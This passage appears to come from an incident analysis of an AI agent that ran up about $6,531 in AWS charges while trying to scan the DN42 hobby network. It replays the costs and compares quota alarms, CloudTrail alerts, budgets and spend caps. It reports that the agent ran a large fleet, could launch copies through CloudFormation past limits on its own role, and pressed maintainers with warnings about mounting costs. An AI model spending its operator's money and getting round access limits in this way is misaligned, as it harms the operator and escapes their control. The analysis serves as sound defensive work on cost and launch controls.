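There is also some evidence of traffic. Once participants decided that the agent was malicious, they set out to waste its tokens and its operator's AWS resources, and Lan Tian's account includes a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is outgoing traffic). But the agent described its machines as "standing by", and after the shutdown the operator still asked the maintainers to accept the registration. The planned scan of DN42 therefore probably never ran at full scale, although the machines could have sent other traffic.

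Running five machines in one region requires a Standard quota of at least 240 vCPUs there. If machines alone produced the bill in 24 hours, the account ran an average of about 6,100 vCPUs. That would be a surprisingly high quota for someone scanning a hobby network, which suggests that traffic made up a good part of the cost. The agent could also have spread its machines over several regions, each with its own quota.

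### The replay

The replay uses these assumptions, none of which comes from the record:

- The agent launches one copy at the start and another every half hour, all in one region where nothing else is running.
- Every copy keeps running, and the account pays only for machines.
- The card charge arrives after 24 hours.
- A quota alarm fires two minutes after usage crosses its threshold, an alert on an API call takes five minutes, and billing data take 8 to 24 hours.

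The timeline assumes a new copy every half hour because that gives 48 copies in 24 hours and machine charges of about $6,300, close to the real bill. Running all 48 copies requires a quota of at least 11,520 vCPUs. With a smaller quota, AWS would refuse the later copies. The quota alarms and the CreateStack alert would still fire at the times in the table, but spending would grow more slowly, so the budget alert and the spend limit could trigger later. With a quota of 256 vCPUs, for example, spending would take more than nine hours to reach $100, instead of less than three.

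| Alarm or cap | When it fires | Cost by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed count of 100 vCPUs | First copy, after 2 minutes | Under $1 |
| 80% of a 256-vCPU quota | First copy, after 2 minutes | Under $1 |
| Alert on CreateStack calls | First copy, after 5 minutes | About $1 |
| 80% of a 1,152-vCPU quota | Fourth copy, after 1 hour 32 minutes | $34 |
| 80% of a 5,000-vCPU quota | 17th copy, after about 8 hours | $740 |
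| 80% of a 15,000-vCPU quota | Never | No alarm |
| AWS Budgets alert at $25 | After 9 to 25 hours | $980 to the full bill |
| AWS spend limit of $100 | After about 11 hours, if its data are 8 hours old | $1,300 |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Never, because it doesn't cover virtual machines | No cap |
| Card charge | After 24 hours | $6,300 |

The percentage alarm's result depends almost entirely on the account's vCPU quota, which nobody has published. With a quota of 256 vCPUs, the first copy brings utilization to 94%, and AWS refuses the second because only 16 vCPUs are left. The quota is then more useful than the alarm, because it limits the machine charges to $258 a day even if nobody responds. But if that was the real quota, and the agent stayed in one region, nearly all of the $6,531.30 must have come from something other than these machines.

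With a quota of 1,152 vCPUs, three copies take utilization to 62.5%, a fourth takes it to 83%, and a fifth wouldn't fit. The alarm fires only once the last copy that AWS will allow is running, so it gives no warning before the quota stops further growth. The four copies would continue to cost $43 an hour.

A high quota could have kept the alarm from firing if the fleet was much smaller than the one in the replay. If the complaint about 30 servers was accurate and they were all in one region, usage peaked at 1,440 vCPUs, and an 80% alarm would never have fired in an account with a quota of 1,800 or more.

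The alarm at 100 vCPUs would have fired on the first copy, because the first five machines had to be running before the rest could happen. That is true whether the agent went on to launch five more or fifty, and whether the money went on machines or traffic. Any threshold below 240 vCPUs would have worked.

An alert on launches would have been nearly as fast, but only with the right filter. A rule for names ending in .48xlarge would miss an m8g.12xlarge. InfoQ recommends banning expensive instance families, but a ban would have had to name the size, because a list of expensive families could easily omit m8g, an ordinary general-purpose family that also includes small, cheap machines.

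The CreateStack alert avoids this problem because it ignores machine types. It also sends a new message each time the replay creates another copy, 48 in all, while the alarm at 100 vCPUs sends one message and then stays on. For an operator who isn't paying close attention, the repeated messages could matter more than the three-minute difference in speed.

The $25 budget alert follows a recommendation in *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, which gives a command for creating a $50 monthly budget with an email at 50%. The post recommends this as a way to find out before the bill reaches $6,531. In the replay, spending passes $25 after about 77 minutes, but the email arrives at least eight hours later, and with day-old billing data it arrives after the card charge. The post names the example budget "agent-kill-switch" but acknowledges that it doesn't stop anything. The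 post also suggests a scheduled program that checks the bill every hour and kills the agent. Checking hourly would gain little because the program would read the same late data.

A spending cap could not have helped in May 2026 because AWS did not announce its spend limits until September. With a limit in place, the final cost might have been close to the $1,300 in the table, since AWS stops the project's resources itself.

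### If nobody reads the message

The costs in the table are those at the moment each alarm fires. What the operator finally pays depends on what happens next. If the alarm at 100 vCPUs fires two minutes into the replay, the possible outcomes are far apart:

| Response to the alarm | Machine charges after 24 hours |
| --- | --- |
| A program blocks launches and stops the machines within 10 minutes | About $2 |
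| A program blocks launches but leaves the first copy running | $258 |
| A person reads the message 8 hours later and stops everything | $740 |
| Nobody reads the message | $6,300 |

A notification that arrives within two minutes saves no money if nobody reads it. Automatically blocking new launches, while leaving running machines alone, costs about a third as much as waiting eight hours for a person to respond. For this agent, the block would have to cover CreateStack as well as RunInstances, because CloudFormation can launch machines through a separate role that a policy on the agent's own role doesn't restrict.

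It is hard to know whether the operator would have read an alarm. The operator answered the agent's request for permission on May 9, so they might have noticed an alarm that day, but they then let the agent run until the card charge. The blog post says the operator had set no billing alarm, though it doesn't say how its author knew.

The agent tried to speed up the registration by repeatedly telling DN42's maintainers that its machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour". The maintainers couldn't stop the machines, and by then several participants wanted the bill to grow. The same warning sent to the operator's phone might have ended the incident that afternoon.

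After stopping the agent, the operator planned to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits a second. The new key would help if it did not permit launching machines or creating stacks. The scanning limit would not help, because an idle machine costs as much per hour as a busy one and the agent could still make copies. The first key's expiry the following week would also have offered little protection, because it would have ended the agent's API calls but left every machine running.

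The operator's message also mentions stopping the agent but not deleting its machines. In the replay, the 48 copies cost $516 an hour by the end of the first day. If the operator had stopped the agent but left its machines running, the bill would have roughly doubled in the next 12 hours.
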